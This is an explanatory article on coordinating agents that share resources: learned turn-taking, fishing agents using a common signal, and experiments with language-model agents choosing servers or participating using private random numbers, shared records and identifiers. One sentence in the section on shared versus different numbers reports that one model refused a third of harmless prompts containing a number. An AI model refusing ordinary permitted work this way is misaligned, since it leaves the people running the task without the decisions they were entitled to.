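With one signal value, the same two cars charge every time and the other five never do. The figures are the same for 70 cars and 20 charging points, so the designer doesn't need to add signal values as long as the number of charging points grows in proportion to the number of cars.

More signal values make the result fairer but slow down learning. In Cigler's simulations, the learning time grew roughly in proportion to the number of signal values, K. Slow learning is a problem when agents come and go. Cigler simulated 32 agents that shared one resource and sometimes restarted with a random table. With 32 signal values, their learned turns were no better than random access once an agent restarted about every 31 slots. With 160 values, the same happened with only one restart every 310 slots.

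The rule also depends on agents obeying it. A selfish agent can use a resource at every signal value until all the others give up. Cigler therefore proposes a different scheme for selfish agents, which charges a fixed price for each successful use.

### Fishing in turns

Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, left out the prescribed rule to test whether selfish agents would learn to take turns on their own. They trained groups of up to 64 small neural networks to fish from a shared stock. Each network adjusted its behaviour to raise its own long-term revenue, and saw only its last effort, its last revenue and the current signal. The signal was a repeating sequence of numbers unrelated to the fish.

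In one group of four, agents 1 and 3 learned to fish when the signal was an odd number, and agents 2 and 4 when it was even. Without the signal, all four fished at every step, at about 40% of their maximum effort. In a group of two whose signal cycled through three numbers, the agents took turns fishing on the first two and both rested on the third, which gave the stock time to recover.

The signal raised the agents' total revenue by 258% on average and by up to 3,306%. It also widened, by 46% on average, the range of conditions in which the fish survived. The gains were largest when fish were scarce and fell below 10% when they were abundant. The highest percentages should be read with some caution, because groups that wiped out the fish early earned very little, so even a modest catch would be a very large percentage increase.

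Even with the signal, larger groups had more trouble sustaining the fish stock. Danassis and colleagues expressed the natural stock as a percentage of the level at which the fish would survive even if everyone fished at full effort. Eight agents with the signal could sustain a stock at 40% of that level, but 32 failed at 50% and 64 failed at 80%. Without the signal, groups of 32 and 64 never sustained a stock that full effort would have exhausted.

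The signal helped even when the length of its cycle did not match the number of agents. For 32 agents, a cycle of 16 numbers raised total revenue by 263%, and a cycle of 48 raised it by 474%. But when Danassis and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, the agents never fished sustainably, with or without the signal.

### Nine jobs and two servers

These networks trained for up to 5,000 fishing episodes, but language-model agents may have to share a resource without such practice. In an experiment published in November 2026, Ezaki and colleagues gave 16 agents one computing job each and four rounds to finish it. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. The researchers instructed each agent to complete its own job.

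Server B could handle two jobs per round. Server A was down for the first two rounds and could then handle six. The status report was two rounds late, so it still listed A as unavailable in the last two rounds, when A was working again. If a server received too many requests, a lottery decided which ones succeeded.

The agents first had to discover that A had recovered. To test this, the experimenters' code sent every job to B for two rounds and then let the remaining 12 agents choose. With the basic instructions, no agent running GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 tried A. Adding a 69-word description of how A might recover raised the share that tried A to 58% for Luna and 99% for Haiku. Haiku's agents then crowded onto A, and in 11 of 12 groups none used B. The description had almost no effect when the status report used a more compact layout.

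Another test isolated the problem of dividing the jobs. Code controlled the first three rounds and left nine agents with one round to go. A could take six jobs and B two, so eight of the nine could finish. All nine agents received the same text. In some groups it included a correct record that A had just completed a job, and in others it also gave each agent its own random number. The average number of jobs completed, over 24 groups per condition, was:

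| Model | No record | Shared record | Shared record and private number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | 6.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

With the shared record alone, Luna, Haiku, Sol and Opus sent nearly every request to A. Gemini made the opposite mistake and sent 68% of its requests to B, the smaller server. The record clearly helped only Sol, which had almost never tried A without it.

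If all nine agents choose A, each has a 67% chance of success, but a single agent that switched to B would be certain to succeed. The best split, seven requests to A and two to B, is a Nash equilibrium, so selfishness does not explain the crowding.

### Where the benchmark of 7.40 jobs comes from

Since the nine agents cannot see one another's choices, the fair comparison is the independent-choice benchmark. If m of the nine agents choose A and the rest choose B, the number of completed jobs is

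min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2)

Let p be the probability that an agent chooses A. Moving one agent from B to A gains a job at A if at most five of the other eight agents are there. It loses a job at B if at most one of the other eight is there. The best p makes these two events equally likely. At p = 0.741, each has a probability of about 34%, and the possible results are:

| Agents that choose A | Jobs completed | Probability |
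|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 6.7% |
| 8 | 7 | 21.2% |
| 6 or 7 | 8 | 53.8% |
| 5 | 7 | 12.7% |
| 4 or fewer | 6 or fewer | 5.6% |

The average is 7.40 jobs. Selfish agents that knew both capacities and the number of competitors would choose A slightly too often, with probability 0.81, and complete 7.29 jobs. With only the shared record, all five models completed fewer jobs than either figure.

Telling the agents that nine of them remained did not solve the problem. Haiku's agents still all chose A. Luna's agents spread out more with one layout of the status report and less with the other. Every agent received this information in the same form, as with the route-choice warnings.

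### Different numbers or the same number

The private numbers came without any explanation, yet they helped Sol and Gemini. To find out whether the agents needed different numbers or just any number, Ezaki and colleagues generated 24 random numbers and showed each one to nine agents. In one condition, all nine agents in a group had the same number. In the other, the experimenters regrouped the numbers so that each agent in a group had a different one. All the agents also saw the success record:

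| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol sent 74% of its requests to A when the group shared a number and 73% when the numbers differed. For Gemini, the corresponding shares were 66% and 67%. Individual behaviour therefore hardly changed, and the improvement came from which agents made which choice.

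Sol appears to have treated the number roughly as a threshold. In a separate test, it never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but chose it two thirds of the time when the number was higher. When a whole group had the same number, its agents therefore tended to make the same choice. Seventeen of the 24 groups sent every request to A. The other seven sent most of theirs to B and completed only two to four jobs.

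Giving each agent a private number does not help if the model ignores it. Haiku's agents always chose A regardless of their number, and Luna's nearly always did. Opus refused to answer a third of the prompts that contained a number, and each refusal counted as a decision to wait.

### Explicit rules

How agents use their number depends less on the model when they have an explicit rule. In one version, the rule was to choose B if the agent's number was below 0.22, which is close to two in nine, and A otherwise. Sol and Haiku followed it every time and completed 7.46 jobs on average. Luna made two mistakes in 216 decisions and completed 7.42.

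A looser version sent agents with low numbers to B but let the others choose. Haiku still completed about 7.4 jobs. Luna averaged 5.25 in one test, because more than half of the agents that could choose also went to B. It averaged 7.67 in another test, where the agents were told that nine of them remained.

Even if every agent follows the full rule, the group may not complete eight jobs, because the number of agents with low draws varies. The expected result with fresh random numbers is 7.37, and the 7.46 came from slightly lucky draws. To complete eight every time, the operator could replace the independent draws with assigned roles, dealing out the numbers 1 to 9 without repeats and sending the holders of 1 and 2 to B.

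### When crowding costs nothing

Agents that all choose the same server do not always lose work. Ezaki and colleagues varied the capacity, the number of jobs and the time left:

| Situation | Most jobs possible | Jobs completed if all choose A |
|---|---|---|
| Nine jobs, A takes six, one round left | 8 | 6 |
| Nine jobs, A takes three, one round left | 5 | 3 |
| Six jobs, A takes six, one round left | 6 | 6 |
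| Nine jobs, A takes six, two rounds left | 9 | 9 |

After seeing the success record, Haiku's agents chose A every time, and their results matched the last column. Luna's agents did the same with six jobs or two rounds left. When A could take only three jobs, the record led more of Luna's agents to choose A, which reduced completions from 4.71 to 3.75.

Crowding can also delay jobs without making any miss their deadlines. In a test where both servers worked from the start, the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 Luna agents first chose A. The ten whose requests failed then switched to B, and the eight that still had unfinished jobs after that returned to A. Every job met its deadline, but the average job took 1.25 rounds, compared with 0.83 when the agents could not see the counts.

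### Identifiers as accidental cues

Software often attaches identifiers to agents and records, and models may use these as cues even if nobody intended it. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studied this in October 2026 with groups of four agents. Each agent decided whether to participate in an unspecified activity, and the group's goal was for one third of its members to participate. The loss was the squared difference between the share that participated and one third.

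GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash usually participated when the identifier, read as a number, fell in the lowest third of its possible range. The result for the group depended on how the identifiers varied:

| Input | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly one agent participates (calculated) | 0.007 |
| Independent draws with probability 1/3 (calculated) | 0.056 |
| A different random identifier or number for each agent | 0.041–0.051 |
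| The same random identifier for all four | 0.19–0.21 |
| Different identifiers with the same creation time | 0.37–0.39 |

When all four agents saw the same identifier, the average participation rate changed little. But 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with about 20% for independent choices. The loss was higher than the 0.111 that would result if nobody ever participated.

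Giving each agent a different identifier is not always enough to coordinate them. One common type of identifier begins with its creation time, so all those created in 2026 fall near the bottom of the range. More than 90% of the agents with such identifiers participated. Simple numbers also failed. Sol's agents numbered 1 to 4 participated in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups, respectively, an average of more than two agents per group instead of one.

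Telling agents to choose randomly and independently of one another made unanimous choices less common, but with a shared identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous.

Giving each agent a private random number worked much better. In all 768 answers, Sol, Gemini and GPT-6 Luna participated exactly when their number was below one third. Luna had almost entirely ignored its number in the server experiment. The participation task stated a target share, which may have made it obvious how to use the number, but Luna also used reasoning in this task and not in the server experiment.

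### Comparing the options

The seven cars with two charging points can serve to compare the main ways of making agents act differently. As before, an overload leaves every car uncharged. The last two columns give the average number of cars charged per round:

| Option | Information needed | Fairness | All seven want to charge | Each wants to charge half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private random draws | The right probability, given demand and capacity | Equal chances every round | 0.94 | 0.94 |
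| Assigned roles | A list of the cars | Equal if turns rotate | 2 | 1 |
| Learned turns | A common signal, the car's own results and whether a point is free | Equal chances, but unequal shares if there are few signal values | 2 after learning | 1 if cars keep unused turns |
| Central scheduler | Current requests and capacity | Depends on its rule | 2 | 1.93 |

Private draws need the least organisation, and new agents can join easily. A draw can determine whether an agent acts or when, as with the random delay in car chargers. The remaining waste depends on the problem. On the two servers it is only 0.6 jobs out of a possible eight, because a crowded server still completes as many as it can. At the charging points the waste is much larger, because an overload stops everyone. A selfish driver has a reason to ignore the draw and try every time.

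Assigned roles remove this waste as long as every agent uses its turn, but someone has to keep the list of turns up to date. Learned turns require no list, but they take time to develop and work poorly when demand is irregular. Under Cigler's rule, other agents would claim an unused turn, and its owner would collide with them when it returned.

A scheduler can give an unused place to another agent, which is why it does so much better when demand varies. But it has the usual drawbacks of a central controller, including reliance on honest requests. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinating AI that assigns jobs one by one and updates the remaining capacity after each. They have not tested it, but propose comparing it with a simple capacity-based scheduler in conditions where reports arrive late. Any scheduler also needs current information about capacity. On the two servers, a scheduler that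 relied on the late status report would send jobs only to B and complete two, compared with six when all the agents crowd onto A.
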